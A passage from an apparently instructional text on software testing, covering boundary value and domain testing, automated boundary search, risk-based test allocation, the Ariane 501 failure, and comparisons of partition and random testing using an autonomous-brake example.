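The login procedure works on one quantity at a time, and Hamburg and Roman say that it doesn't readily apply when the border depends on several. One simple extension is to vary one input at a time. *Complexity of Equivalence Class and Boundary Value Testing Methods* (Arnicane, 2009) describes a version that tests each input at its minimum, just above it, just below its maximum and at its maximum, while the other inputs keep an ordinary value. One more test gives every input its ordinary value. If each of N inputs has a single class of valid values, that makes 4N + 1 tests, or 41 for ten inputs. Testing all combinations of the five values would take 5^10 tests, or about 9.8 million.

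Testers vary one input at a time on the assumption that a failure rarely needs two unusual values at once. This also makes failures easy to interpret, because only one input is at an extreme. But the method can miss a border that depends on two inputs together. For the brake, with 50 metres and 20 metres per second as the ordinary values, it gives nine tests. A program with 1.3 in place of 1.5 would pass all of them, because none falls in its failure region.

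Tools can handle some dependent boundaries automatically if the specification is written in a formal language. *DSpec2Test* (2026) presents a tool that reads specifications in Dafny, a language for programs with mathematical proofs. The tool sets one variable to a boundary value and leaves the others free. For a function that fetches item x from a list, for example, it tests the first position and the last, which depends on the list's length. If a numeric variable has no stated limits, the tool uses −100 and 100, which are arbitrary and may be far from any real boundary.

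White and Cohen (1980), in *A Domain Strategy for Computer Program Testing*, proposed a geometric method for borders that depend on several inputs. It uses "ON" points, which lie exactly on a border, and "OFF" points, which lie a small distance ε away on the side that doesn't include the border. The car should brake when the distance is exactly 1.5 times the closing speed, so the braking class includes its border. The car should therefore brake at the ON points but not at the OFF points.

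White, Cohen and Zeil set out the argument for a program with two inputs in the paper reprinted by Chandrasekaran and colleagues. If a border is a straight line, two points fix its position. The tester picks two ON points, A and B, and an OFF point, C, opposite some point between them. If the program's border has moved inwards past A and B, the program fails at both. If the border has moved outwards past C, the program fails at C. A tilted border also puts at least one of the points on the wrong side, unless the tilt is very small. If all three tests pass, the program's border must cross both the line from A to C and the line from B to C. Both lines stay within ε of the intended border, so the program's border is off by at most ε where it crosses them.

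With three inputs, a border is a flat surface, and three points fix its position. In general, N inputs require N ON points and one OFF point per border. Conditions that test whether two quantities are equal or unequal need up to N + 3 points. A path with P conditions therefore needs at most P × (N + 3) tests, or 65 for ten inputs and five conditions. This total grows linearly with the number of inputs, whereas the number of input combinations multiplies with each added input.

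The guarantee holds only if the borders are straight, neighbouring classes use different formulas, coincidental correctness does not occur, and the programmer has not forgotten a branch. The inputs should also be continuous, or at least come in steps that are small compared with the size of the classes.

The bigger practical problem is the number of paths. A loop that may run any number of times creates a new path for each number, so a program can have infinitely many. White later judged the total effort "unacceptable for any practical program". Zeil and White proved that, under these assumptions, testing any single condition requires at most m + n + 1 paths in a program with m inputs and n internal variables. But they had no efficient way to find the smallest sufficient set of paths.

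### Boundary tests for the brake

At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the two-value tests are 30.0 metres, where the car should brake, and 30.1 metres, where it shouldn't. Both tests need a pedestrian in the camera image. If the image showed a rubbish bin instead, a program that never brakes for bins would behave correctly wherever its border was.

Those two tests check the rule at only one speed. A program that brakes at 30 metres or less, whatever the speed, passes both. The domain strategy therefore adds ON points at other speeds, such as 15.0 metres at 10 metres per second and 45.0 metres at 30 metres per second. The program with the fixed limit fails at 45.0 metres because it does not brake until the car is 30 metres away.

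The two added ON points and the OFF point at 30.1 metres would be enough if we knew the program's border was straight. But suppose the program calculates the limit as 3 + 1.1v + 0.01v², where v is the closing speed. This gives 15 metres at 10 metres per second and 45 metres at 30, so the ON points pass. At 20 metres per second it gives 29 metres, so the car brakes a metre too late. The OFF point still passes, but the test at 30.0 metres fails and reveals the mistake.

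A computer's arithmetic can also shift the border slightly. At 20.2 metres per second, the limit should be 30.3 metres. A program that stores these numbers in the usual 64-bit binary format calculates 1.5 × 20.2 as 30.299999999999997, because the format can't represent 20.2 exactly. So it doesn't brake at 30.3 metres, even though the programmer typed the rule correctly. The tests at 20 metres per second don't reveal this error, because the program calculates 1.5 × 20 as exactly 30. The programmer can avoid the problem by storing the readings as whole numbers of tenths, since 1.5 × 202 is exactly 303.

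A programmer might also write the rule as a division, "distance divided by closing speed is at most 1.5". This is the same rule for positive speeds, but it behaves differently at zero and below. At a speed of zero, many programming languages stop the program with an error. Others return infinity for 10 divided by 0, so the program correctly doesn't brake. But they return "not a number" for 0 divided by 0, so the program also doesn't brake when the distance is 0. The original rule requires braking there, because 0 is at most 1.5 times 0.

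Negative closing speeds are worse, because they can make the program brake when it shouldn't. If a pedestrian 10 metres ahead is moving away from the car at 1 metre per second, the closing speed is −1. Under the original rule, the car brakes only if the distance is less than −1.5 metres, so it doesn't brake. But 10 divided by −1 is −10, which is less than 1.5, so the program with the division brakes. If the sensor can report negative speeds, zero is a boundary in this program but an ordinary value in the specification, so a tester who derived tests only from the specification would have no particular reason to try it.

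The resulting tests, all with a pedestrian in the picture, are:

| Closing speed (m/s) | Distance (m) | Brake? | A mistake that the test catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.0 | 29.9 | yes | "equal to" typed for "at most" |
| 20.0 | 30.0 | yes | "less than" typed for "at most" |
| 20.0 | 30.1 | no | 1.6 typed for 1.5 |
| 10.0 | 15.0 | yes | a limit that is too short at low speeds |
| 30.0 | 45.0 | yes | a fixed limit of 30 metres |
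| 20.2 | 30.3 | yes | rounding in binary arithmetic |
| 0.0 | 0.0 | yes | division by zero |
| 0.0 | 0.1 | no | division by zero |
| −1.0 | 10.0 | no | division by a negative speed |

### Boundaries that nobody wrote down

Programs often have boundaries that their specifications don't mention. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (Dobslaw, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and Feldt, 2020) distinguishes expected boundaries, which a tester derives from a specification, from actual boundaries, where the finished program's behaviour changes. *A New Software Testing Approach Based on Domain Analysis of Specifications and Programs* (Zhao, Lyu and Min) likewise analyses the input domains of both the specification and the program. In the login example, the specification sets no upper limit on the length of a rejected login. But if the program copies the text into a space for 256 characters before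 checking its length, a longer text might crash it.

Dobslaw and colleagues found such a discrepancy in the date functions of the programming language Julia. Version 1.1.1 gave the largest possible date as 31 December of the year 252,522,163,911,149. Later dates should have been invalid, but Julia accepted the following day. When the researchers raised the year by one and kept 31 December, Julia gave no error but produced a date whose day was the 28th. Julia did report an error if the month or the day was out of range. Few people need dates that far in the future, but a corrupted file or a malicious user could supply one, and the program would continue with a wrong date.

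AI models often omit unstated boundaries from the tests they write. Shi and colleagues checked which boundary values the models had tried for each input. The models covered more than 93% of the values for true-or-false inputs, since the code shows both possibilities. But they tried negative numbers in only 23.8% of the cases where these were relevant, empty inputs in 38.8%, and "null", a marker for a missing value, in 34.8%. The gaps were larger in complex functions but also occurred in simple ones.

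### Searching for boundaries automatically

A program can also search for actual boundaries by running the tested software on many pairs of similar inputs and looking for large changes in the output. Feldt and Dobslaw proposed a measure for this in 2019, the program derivative. For a program P and two inputs a and b, it is

output distance between P(a) and P(b) ÷ input distance between a and b.

The tester decides how to measure the two distances. Like a derivative in calculus, which is large where a function changes steeply, the program derivative is large where a small change in the input makes a big difference to the output.

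*Automated black-box boundary value detection* introduces AutoBVA, a tool that searches for pairs with a high program derivative. One of the programs in the experiments was bytecount, which converts a number of bytes into readable text, such as 2,099 into "2.1 kB". It is among the most widely copied pieces of code on the programming site Stack Overflow and has a known bug. For numerical inputs, AutoBVA takes the difference between the numbers as the input distance. Its output distance is simply the difference in length between the two outputs when printed as text:

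| Input a | Input b | Output for a | Output for b | Output distance | Input distance | Program derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99,948 | 99,949 | 99.9 kB | 99.9 kB | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 99,949 | 99,951 | 99.9 kB | 100.0 kB | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 99,949 | 99,950 | 99.9 kB | 100.0 kB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 999,949,999 | 999,950,000 | 999.9 MB | 1.0 GB | 2 | 1 | 2 |

AutoBVA starts from a random input. Ordinary random sampling would produce mostly very large numbers, so the tool also varies the number of digits. One of its search methods then moves away from the starting input in steps that double in size until the output distance grows. It then repeatedly halves the gap until it has two neighbouring inputs on either side of the change. A simpler method compares the starting input only with its immediate neighbours. In 30-second runs on bytecount, the doubling method found about 57 pairs on average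 and the simpler one about 10. The simpler method found far more pairs than the doubling method in the other three programs studied closely, but many were near-duplicates.

The tool groups similar pairs so a tester needs to look at only a few examples. It formed eight groups for bytecount. The researchers judged 21 of the boundaries to be expected, including the six changes of unit, such as from "999.9 kB" to "1.0 MB". Four were unexpected. In one case, the program returned "1000.0 EB" for an input of about 10^21 bytes but crashed when the input was one byte larger, because it had no letter for a larger unit. The program also accepted the logical value "true" and returned "trueB". Most of the other pairs were not very useful, such as the change from "-9B" to "-10B", where the text only gets longer.

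The researchers also ran AutoBVA on 613 functions from Julia's standard library and found candidate boundaries in roughly 70% of them. One function, which should return the larger of two numbers, reported an error when one was −1 and the other was a very large number in certain formats. Julia's developers replied that this was not unexpected, and the researchers then added an explanation to the documentation.

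That exchange shows why the tool can't replace a specification. It finds jumps in the output but has no oracle for checking whether they are in the right place. In the brake program with the mistyped 1.2, it would find the jump between 24.0 and 24.1 metres at 20 metres per second, but a tester would still have to know that the jump belongs at 30 metres. The choice of output distance also affects which jumps it finds. AutoBVA missed changes from one error message to another of the same length.

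A forgotten branch is even harder to find this way, because the program's output doesn't jump where the branch should be. In the earlier example of the dirty distance sensor, a program without the special branch brakes at a reading of 0 metres just as it does at 0.1. The program derivative there is zero, so AutoBVA would miss the boundary that the specification requires.

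## Finding the critical cases and dividing effort by risk

Boundary tests begin with a value at which a program's behaviour should change, but many dangerous situations involve no such value. When a child runs out from behind a parked van, a car's braking rule stays the same, and nothing in the rule's text would lead a tester to try that situation. The tester has to find it by working back from the accident to its possible causes, or by knowing what has gone wrong before.

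### Working back from the harm

ISTQB's *Certified Tester Advanced Level Test Management* (2024), a syllabus for test managers, lists several formal methods common in safety-critical work. In hazard analysis, analysts look for the dangerous conditions behind each risk. In fault tree analysis, they start with a failure and work back to the defects that could cause it, then to the mistakes that could cause those defects, and so on to the root causes. In failure mode and effect analysis, they list possible failures with their causes and effects, and rate each failure for severity and ease of detection.

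For the brake, a fault tree could start with a car hitting a child who has run out from behind a van. Perhaps the detector didn't recognise a child half hidden by the van, or the distance sensor was still measuring the van. Or perhaps both worked, but the software was slow to use the new distance. Each cause suggests a test.

The slow software might average the last five distance readings to smooth out noise. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stationary lorry 60 metres ahead when a child steps out 10 metres ahead. The rule requires braking at 15 metres, so the car should brake at once. But the average still includes four readings of about 60 metres. Over the next five readings it falls from 51 metres to 40, 30, 19 and then 8, so the car brakes 0.4 seconds late, when the child is 6 metres away. Even with hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs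 about 7 metres to stop, so it hits the child. Without the averaging, it would have stopped with almost 3 metres to spare.

A boundary test that supplies five equal readings of 15.0 metres would pass, because the fault appears only when the distance suddenly jumps. A tester who works back from the accident has a reason to try such a jump.

### Past failures and informed guesses

Testers also find critical cases by remembering earlier failures, a technique ISTQB calls error guessing. The tester considers how the program has behaved in the past, what mistakes its developers tend to make and how similar programs have failed. In a more systematic version, called a fault attack, the tester lists possible mistakes and failures and designs tests to expose them. For the brake, the list might include a camera that freezes and keeps sending the same picture of an empty road.

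Such lists need regular updates. Developers learn to avoid familiar mistakes, so old entries become less effective. Testers also have to add newly discovered serious defects without letting the list grow too long.

For *The Role of the Tester's Knowledge in Exploratory Software Testing* (2012), Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius filmed eight professionals in 12 sessions of their normal testing work and asked them to think aloud. One tester knew that buffer overflows, in which text too long for its storage spills into neighbouring memory, had occurred in the product before. He entered texts of the maximum length, and the end of one soon appeared in a different dialogue box.

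Another tester knew that customers sometimes had to upgrade the software mid-project, which the company didn't officially support. The tester saved a complex model in the old version, opened it in the new one and found a failure. Any tester could have derived the maximum length as a boundary value, but the idea for the second test came from knowing the customers.

### The loss of Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that the rocket didn't need. Ariane 5's two navigation units were almost the same as those of Ariane 4, and one of their functions aligned them before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could resume an interrupted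 countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure, but its engineers kept the function so that the two rockets would have the same software.

The failure depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. According to BTW Media, the function converted a number related to this velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and after about 37 seconds the number was too large. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The backup unit stopped first, and the active unit, which ran identical software, stopped about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then processed the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred.

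The engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion might fail and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values small enough. The velocity variable, one of the three, did stay small enough on Ariane 4. But the project's partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification, and the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables.

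The tests missed the fault largely because of the same omission. The supplier tested the units rigorously against environmental conditions but never simulated the motion of an Ariane 5 flight. Other engineers simulated many complete flights, but with software stand-ins for the navigation units. They had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992. After the accident, simulations with the units' software and the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

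The critical case was a normal Ariane 5 flight. A boundary test just above 32,767 could have revealed the shutdown, but engineers who thought such values impossible might have dismissed the result. They needed to know what values the new rocket would produce. A manufacturer could make the same mistake by testing the example's brake at closing speeds up to 40 metres per second and then installing it in a faster car.

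### Rating risks and allocating tests

A tester who collects boundary values, past failures and possible accidents soon has more tests than time to run them. Risk-based testing is a procedure for dividing that time. Großmann, Felderer and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomy to Assess and Tailor Risk-based Testing in Recent Testing Standards*, describe a version called SmartTesting, which has seven steps:

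1. List the items that could be defective.
2. Estimate how likely each is to be defective, often from records of earlier defects.
3. Estimate the harm a defect would do.
4. Calculate a risk value from the two estimates.
5. Group the values into risk levels.
6. Decide how to test each level.
7. Refine the plan.

A simple version for the brake could rate likelihood and harm from 1 to 5 and multiply them. Likelihood here means how likely the failure is to happen on the road, so it depends both on how often the situation arises and on how often the brake fails in it. The ratings below are invented:

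| Possible failure | Likelihood | Harm | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car doesn't brake for a child who runs out from behind a van | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| A dirty sensor reports 0 metres, and the car brakes for a distant pedestrian | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| The car brakes for a rubbish bin at low speed | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| The car brakes hard on a motorway for a person on a poster | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| The car brakes one reading late | 4 | 1 | 4 |

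The child case ranks first, even though the car will brake for bins more often. ISTQB advises testers to make effort proportional to risk. With 36 hours available, the team would spend 10 on the child case and 8 on the bin case.

Now suppose a colleague argues that children run out so rarely that the likelihood should be one step lower, at 1. The child's score then drops from 10 to 5, which puts the most important test joint third, below the rubbish bin, and cuts its share of the time to about 6 hours.

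The ranking also depends on the numbers chosen for the scale. A child's death is surely more than two and a half times as bad as a bump at low speed, so the team might replace the harm values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. With the original likelihoods, the child now scores 200, the poster 100, the dirty sensor 30, the bin 12 and the late reading 4. The poster has moved from fourth place to second, although the failures are still in the same order of harm. Lowering the child's likelihood to 1 would now leave it tied with the poster for first. ISTQB therefore treats scores from such scales as relative rankings and reserves calculated risk values for cases with extensive, statistically valid data.

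The team can run the tests strictly from the highest risk to the lowest, which deals with the worst dangers early, or first run at least one test for every risk, which gives a quick overview. ISTQB observes that teams often start with the highest risks and switch to covering every risk once as time runs short. If time runs out, managers can see from the list which risks remain and either extend the testing or accept those risks.

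Test results should change the ratings. If the detector misses a child-sized dummy in 3 of the first 20 trials, the team might raise the likelihood from 2 to 4, which doubles the score to 20. The trials don't measure how often children run into the road, so that part of the estimate has to come from other data, such as accident records. Großmann and colleagues also describe RACOMAT, a tool that can prioritize untested parts whose likelihood of failure is most uncertain, so that a low guess is less likely to permanently exclude a failure from testing.

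### What safety standards require

Developers of safety-critical software can't rely only on their own risk ratings. Some standards prescribe test techniques and how much the tests must cover. The requirements are stricter at higher "integrity levels", which reflect how much depends on the software working correctly. ISTQB's example is IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. ISO 26262, a standard for cars, lists boundary value analysis as a method for deriving tests. DO-178C, for aircraft, calls for robustness tests, which check how software responds to abnormal inputs. A velocity too large for the navigation units would have been a suitable input for such a test of Ariane's software.

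ISTQB recommends that tests of safety-critical software at least cover every permitted change between the program's states and attempt every forbidden one. If the brake can be "off", "ready" or "braking", and the specification forbids going directly from "braking" to "off", a tester should try to switch the brake off while the car is braking.

### How testers choose cases in practice

In *How Developers Engineer Test Cases*, Aniche, Treude and Zaidman (2021) asked 13 professional developers to think aloud while testing short functions that process text. Eleven considered boundary or exceptional cases, 48 times in total. They usually picked short, simple inputs and rarely tried large numbers. One developer preferred to wait and see whether extreme values caused problems in real use. Another said he would test more extreme values only if the code was critical, which is an informal version of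 risk-based testing. In a separate survey of 72 developers, 69% said they tested boundaries frequently or all the time, but only 37% said the same about extreme values.

Seven of the 13 developers were at some point unsure what a function should do and accepted its output as correct without checking the documentation. A test based on such an output can't catch a mistake the function already contains. These functions weren't safety-critical, however. Only 13 of the 94 volunteers completed the task, so the developers may also not be typical.

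Experienced testers also draw on what they know about a product and its users. Testers filmed by Itkonen and colleagues found 88 failures. They recognised 41 mainly from knowledge of the system and 20 mainly from knowledge of its field of use, while the other 27 would have been obvious to most software professionals. For example, one tester noticed that an engineering program produced control files for machines that make steel parts even when the parts were concrete. *Towards a Model of Testers' Cognitive Processes* (2020) cites a study of eleven professionals who explored the software freely, compared versions and divided inputs into classes. Beer and Ramler studied three projects at Siemens Austria, one of them for safety-critical railway systems, and concluded in *The Role of Experience in Software Testing Practice* (2008) that test design depends considerably on experience.

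It is less clear how much experience improves the results. In *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (2014), Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues gave 24 practitioners and 46 students 90 minutes to test a text editor. Half of them explored the editor, using what they learned from each test to choose the next, and the other half wrote down their test cases first. Among the explorers, the median practitioner found 9 defects and the median student 6. Among those who wrote test cases first, the medians were 2.5 and 1. Neither difference was statistically significant, but each group had only 12 practitioners and the students were the best 65% of their class, so the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage for experienced testers.

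The choice of method had a much larger effect. The explorers found 292 defects and the others found 64, partly because the others had to spend some of their 90 minutes writing. In an earlier student experiment with the same editor, the test sessions didn't include the writing time, and the number of defects found didn't differ significantly between the two methods.

Other experiments summarised by Itkonen and colleagues suggest that experience helps with particular tasks. Poon and others found that experienced testers overlooked fewer categories of test, especially in complex cases, but made more of some other kinds of mistake. Checklists reduced both omissions and mistakes. In a study of spreadsheet errors, experts in accounting and experts in spreadsheet software both found more errors than novices, and people with both kinds of expertise did far better than those with only one. Professionals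 surveyed by Freitas and Paiva also said that experienced testers were better at finding defects and setting priorities, but this is only their opinion.

### Subjective ratings and blind spots

Risk scores can look more objective than they are. ISTQB acknowledges that, without extensive data, the scores rest on subjective perceptions, and recommends using records from earlier projects and asking several people. Großmann and colleagues describe a method that measures the size and complexity of each requirement and uses an expert system for factors that are harder to measure, such as possible security threats. But if nobody has relevant data, neither approach can determine whether the likelihood for the child should be 1 or 2.

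Teams that don't rate risks still have to decide how to divide their time, and unwritten judgements are hard to challenge. Decisions can be hard to challenge even when several groups agree on them. Several of Ariane's project partners jointly decided which variables to leave unprotected, but they didn't record their reasons in the program text, and outside reviewers would have struggled to find them among the project's many documents. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board recommended giving such justifications the same attention as code and having outsiders examine the substance of the arguments. A team can also recalculate its risk table with other plausible ratings and test every failure that ranks near the top in any version.

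Recalculating the table doesn't help with a failure that nobody has listed. ISTQB warns that teams may raise the same risks in every project and become complacent. Aniche and colleagues cite research on confirmation bias which found that developers focused on tests that showed a program working and neglected those that might make it fail. One study found this bias with or without time pressure. The developers Aniche and colleagues observed did test exceptional cases, perhaps because testing was their only task.

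One remedy is to involve people with different knowledge. An accident investigator may think of situations that would never occur to a programmer, and Poon and others recommend combining testers with different levels of experience. Testers can also watch for failures outside the area they are focusing on. Itkonen and colleagues report that many of the failures in their study turned up there. But in an older experiment by Basili and Selby, which Itkonen and colleagues cite, participants recognised only 70% of the failures they could have observed.

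## How much targeted tests find, and what a pass proves

Targeted tests take time to design, and a tester could spend that time running more tests on random inputs. The design work is worthwhile if it makes finding a failing input much more likely.

### One boundary test or 4,000 random ones

If the brake program's sensors now report distances up to 200 metres and closing speeds up to 50 metres per second, still in steps of a tenth, there are 2,001 × 501 = 1,002,501 possible pairs of readings. The program with "less than" typed for "at most" fails on the 251 pairs in which the distance is exactly 1.5 times the speed, so its failure rate θ is about 1 in 4,000.

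If a tester draws n inputs independently and at random, each one passes with probability 1 − θ. The probability that at least one fails is therefore

1 − (1 − θ)^n.

A hundred random tests have a 2.5% chance of exposing the mistake. The tester needs about 4,000 tests, on average, to see the first failure, and about 12,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one. A single test at 30.0 metres and 20 metres per second is certain to expose the mistake.

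Random testing works much better when the failure region is larger. If the programmer types 1.2 instead of 1.5, the program fails on 3.8% of the pairs, and the tester needs only 27 random tests on average to find a failure. The time it takes to check each result also matters. A computer can work out the right answers for the braking rule, so 4,000 tests take almost no time. If a person had to judge each result, at a minute each, the same tests would take 67 hours.

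### Spreading tests over classes

Most targeted tests are less precise than the one at 30.0 metres. Often the tester only divides the inputs into classes and picks some from each. Suppose there are k classes, the program fails on a share θ_i of the inputs in class i, and the tester draws n_i inputs at random from that class. The probability of at least one failure is then

1 − (1 − θ_1)^n_1 × (1 − θ_2)^n_2 × … × (1 − θ_k)^n_k.

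For the brake, the inputs that call for braking make up 19% of the pairs, and the rest make up 81%. A programmer who types 1.2 for 1.5 makes the program fail on 20% of the braking class and nowhere else. A programmer who types 1.8 makes the car brake too early, so the program fails on 4.6% of the other class and nowhere else. Both programs fail on nearly the same share of all pairs, but the formulas give very different chances of finding the mistake:

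| Tests | 1.2 typed for 1.5 | 1.8 typed for 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 from all inputs | 7.4% | 7.3% |
| 1 from each class | 20.0% | 4.6% |
| 16 from all inputs | 45.8% | 45.7% |
| 8 from each class | 83.2% | 31.4% |
| 3 from the braking class, 13 from the other | 48.8% | 45.8% |

A tester who takes the same number of tests from each class gives the small braking class far more than its share, which helps if the failures are in that class but hurts otherwise. In the last row, the tests are split in proportion to the sizes of the classes, and they do at least as well as random tests against either mistake.

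### The dispute over partition testing

Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the dispute over random testing to two textbooks from the late 1970s. One recommended it for the final testing of a program, and the other called it probably the poorest method. In 1984, Duran and Ntafos compared random testing with one test per class of input by simulating programs with 25 or 50 classes. Each class had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all its inputs and otherwise failed on fewer than 5% of them. One test per class was only slightly better than the same number of random tests, which surprised most people. With 25 classes, 32 random tests were enough to match it, and running seven more tests may well take less work than working out 25 classes.

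Hamlet and Taylor suspected a flaw in the simulation, so they varied the number of classes, the number of tests in each and the failure rates. Random testing remained at least 80% as effective as partition testing through all these changes. The gap widened when they made the failure-prone classes small, so that random tests seldom landed in them. In one version, partition tests had a 71% chance of finding a failure and random tests 48%.

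Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partitioning helps only by adding tests where failures are likely. It made little difference whether all members of a class behave alike, which is the usual argument for testing one value per class. They therefore proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on code that is likely to be wrong, such as code written by the least experienced programmer, code that has failed before, code changed late in the project and code that makes its designer uneasy. However, their simulated programs were unusually bad. In the case taken from Duran and Ntafos, the programs failed on about 4% of inputs, far more than finished software should.

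*Analyzing partition testing strategies* (Weyuker and Jeng, 1991) compared partition and random testing mathematically rather than by simulation. According to Chen and colleagues' account of the results, partition testing does best when one class contains a high concentration of failing inputs. It can do many times worse than random testing when failures are thinly spread over large classes that receive few tests. It never does worse than random testing if all classes are the same size and receive the same number of tests.

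Chen and Yu extended this last result to classes of different sizes. They proved that allocating tests in proportion to class size is the only rule that guarantees a detection probability at least as high as that of random testing, wherever the failures are. This guarantee is useful when the tester knows nothing about their location, but the gain can be small. In a study with planted faults, a version of proportional allocation with equal-sized classes and one test in each improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average and 27% at most. Exact proportions may also require very many tests if one class is tiny, so testers usually have to approximate them.

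All these calculations assume particular failure rates, which a tester doesn't know in advance. Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, treated the rates as uncertain and found that this uncertainty favours partition testing. If the k classes have independent failure rates with the same expected value, partition testing can be up to k times as likely as random testing to find a fault.

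As an extreme example, suppose one class contains nearly all the inputs and nine others are tiny. Each class has a 1% chance of failing on all its inputs and otherwise never fails. Running one test in each class gives a 9.6% chance of finding a failure. Ten random tests would nearly all fall in the big class, so they give only about a 1% chance. But users may rarely supply inputs from the tiny classes either, in which case most of the extra failures would matter only if they did great harm.

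### Boundary tests on real faults

The dispute was mainly about partitions in general, and much of the evidence came from simulations. Reid (1997), in *Software Component Testing*, studied specific techniques on real faults from an aircraft system of about 20,000 lines that was already in service. Reid used the system's failure reports to identify faults that tests of single modules could have caught.

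For each fault, Reid worked out all the inputs that would make the module fail and all the inputs that a tester using a given technique might choose. Comparing the two sets gives the probability that the technique would detect the fault. The result therefore doesn't depend on which inputs a particular tester happened to pick, as it does in most experiments. The averages were:

| Technique | Tests per module | Mean probability of detection |
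|---|---|---|
| Boundary value analysis | 13.6 | 0.79 |
| One value per class | 7.6 | 0.33 |
| Random testing | 8 | about 0.33 |
| Random testing | about 50,000 | about 0.79 |

Boundary value analysis used nearly twice as many tests as choosing one value per class, but the extra tests can't explain its success, since random testing would have needed thousands of times as many to match it. Choosing one value per class did no better than random testing, much as Duran and Ntafos had found. Reid spent considerable time rechecking this result because it was hard to believe.

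The jump from 8 to 50,000 random tests probably means that some faults had large failure regions and others very small ones. The two mistakes in the brake program give a similar pattern. Eight random tests have a 26% chance of exposing the mistyped 1.2 but only a 0.2% chance of exposing the mistyped "less than". Raising the average of the two chances to 79% takes about 3,500 tests, nearly all of them because of the "less than" mistake.

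Reid later discovered that the developers' own tests should have caught three of the faults, but wrong settings in the test equipment had hidden them. Without these three, and with the smallest set of tests that satisfied each technique, boundary value analysis scored 0.75, one value per class scored 0.16, and the best technique based on the program's branches and conditions scored 0.17. The comparison is unfair to techniques based on branches and conditions, however, because the developers had already run tests through every branch and removed the faults those tests exposed.

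Reid studied only one system and warned against applying the numbers elsewhere. He also did not consider how serious each fault was, and even boundary value analysis was certain to miss some faults. Still, the advantage of boundary value analysis was so large that it would probably remain even if the mix of faults changed considerably.

### The price of a well-chosen test

Reid didn't measure how much effort the techniques take. If a computer can check the results, 50,000 random tests may take less effort than 14 that somebody has to work out by hand. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) calculated how much effort a well-chosen test may take before random testing becomes more efficient.

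They imagined an ideal method that divides the inputs into classes whose members all pass or all fail, and tests each class exactly once. Random testing wastes effort by returning to classes it has already tried. Suppose the aim is to test classes that together contain a share x of all inputs. The ideal method is less efficient than random testing if each of its tests takes more than 1/(e·x·(1 − x)) times as long as a random one. For x = 90%, this limit is 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, an ideal one must take less than 41. For 99%, the limit is about 37. In their experiments, the ideal method often had to be considerably faster than the limit to be more efficient. No real method divides inputs this well, so a real method's tests would have to be faster still.

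Adaptive random testing tries to improve on random testing without analyzing the program. The tester runs one random input, then draws, say, ten candidates and runs the one farthest from all the inputs tried so far. The method relies on failing inputs being clustered together. Chen and colleagues describe early experiments in which it needed clearly fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure in 9 of 12 programs, up to 50% fewer. In the other three, the failing inputs were scattered, and the method made little difference.

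Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, objected that such results came from simulations or from programs that failed unreasonably often. They ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs with planted faults and found the method highly inefficient once they counted the time spent calculating distances. For example, a simple version that picks each of 4,000 tests from ten candidates calculates about 80 million distances. Ordinary random testing could run many more tests in that time. Even with a small, fixed number of tests, the method was only slightly better than random testing.

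Chen (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing*, points out that adaptive random testing relies only on failing inputs being next to each other, and suggests also using the shapes, sizes and orientations of failure regions. Boundary tests use more valuable information about where a failure is likely, whereas a tester who spreads tests evenly has to search the whole input domain.

### What a pass rules out

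A passed boundary test is good evidence against the particular mistake it was designed to find, such as typing "less than" instead of "at most".

Hamlet and Taylor imagine a set of targeted tests that could in theory prove a whole program correct. The inputs are divided into classes so that all members of a class should produce the same output, and do, which means one passing test per class is enough. But the tester would have to know that no input behaves differently from the rest of its class, and establishing that amounts to proving the program correct by other means.

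Passing targeted tests also doesn't show how often the program will fail. The brake that averages its last five distance readings passes every boundary test that uses steady readings, but it reacts late when a child steps out in front of a distant lorry. Such a sudden drop in distance might occur in one approach in 100,000 on country roads and one in 1,000 in a city centre. The same program, with the same test results, would then fail 100 times as often in the city.

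The results of random tests from the operational profile depend on the failure rate θ, because a long run of passes becomes less likely as θ rises. Whether a hand-picked input passes or fails doesn't depend on how often users would supply it.

Running the targeted tests until they all pass doesn't solve this problem. Hamlet and Taylor argue that once the developers have fixed the faults the tests exposed, there is no reason to think those tests have any further significance. The passes show that the developers fixed those faults, but they provide little evidence about the faults the tests missed.

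### How many passes show a low failure rate

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that θ is below 0.1%. The tester draws N inputs from the operational profile, and all of them pass. If θ were actually 0.1%, this would happen with probability 0.999^N, and if θ were higher, it would be even less likely. The tester therefore chooses N large enough to make this probability at most 5%:

0.999^N ≤ 0.05, so N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

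A program must pass 2,995 tests without a failure to support the claim, at 95% confidence, that its failure rate θ is below 0.1%. The 95% confidence means that a program with a failure rate of 0.1% or more would pass all the tests at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that θ has a 95% probability of being below 0.1%, because that probability also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

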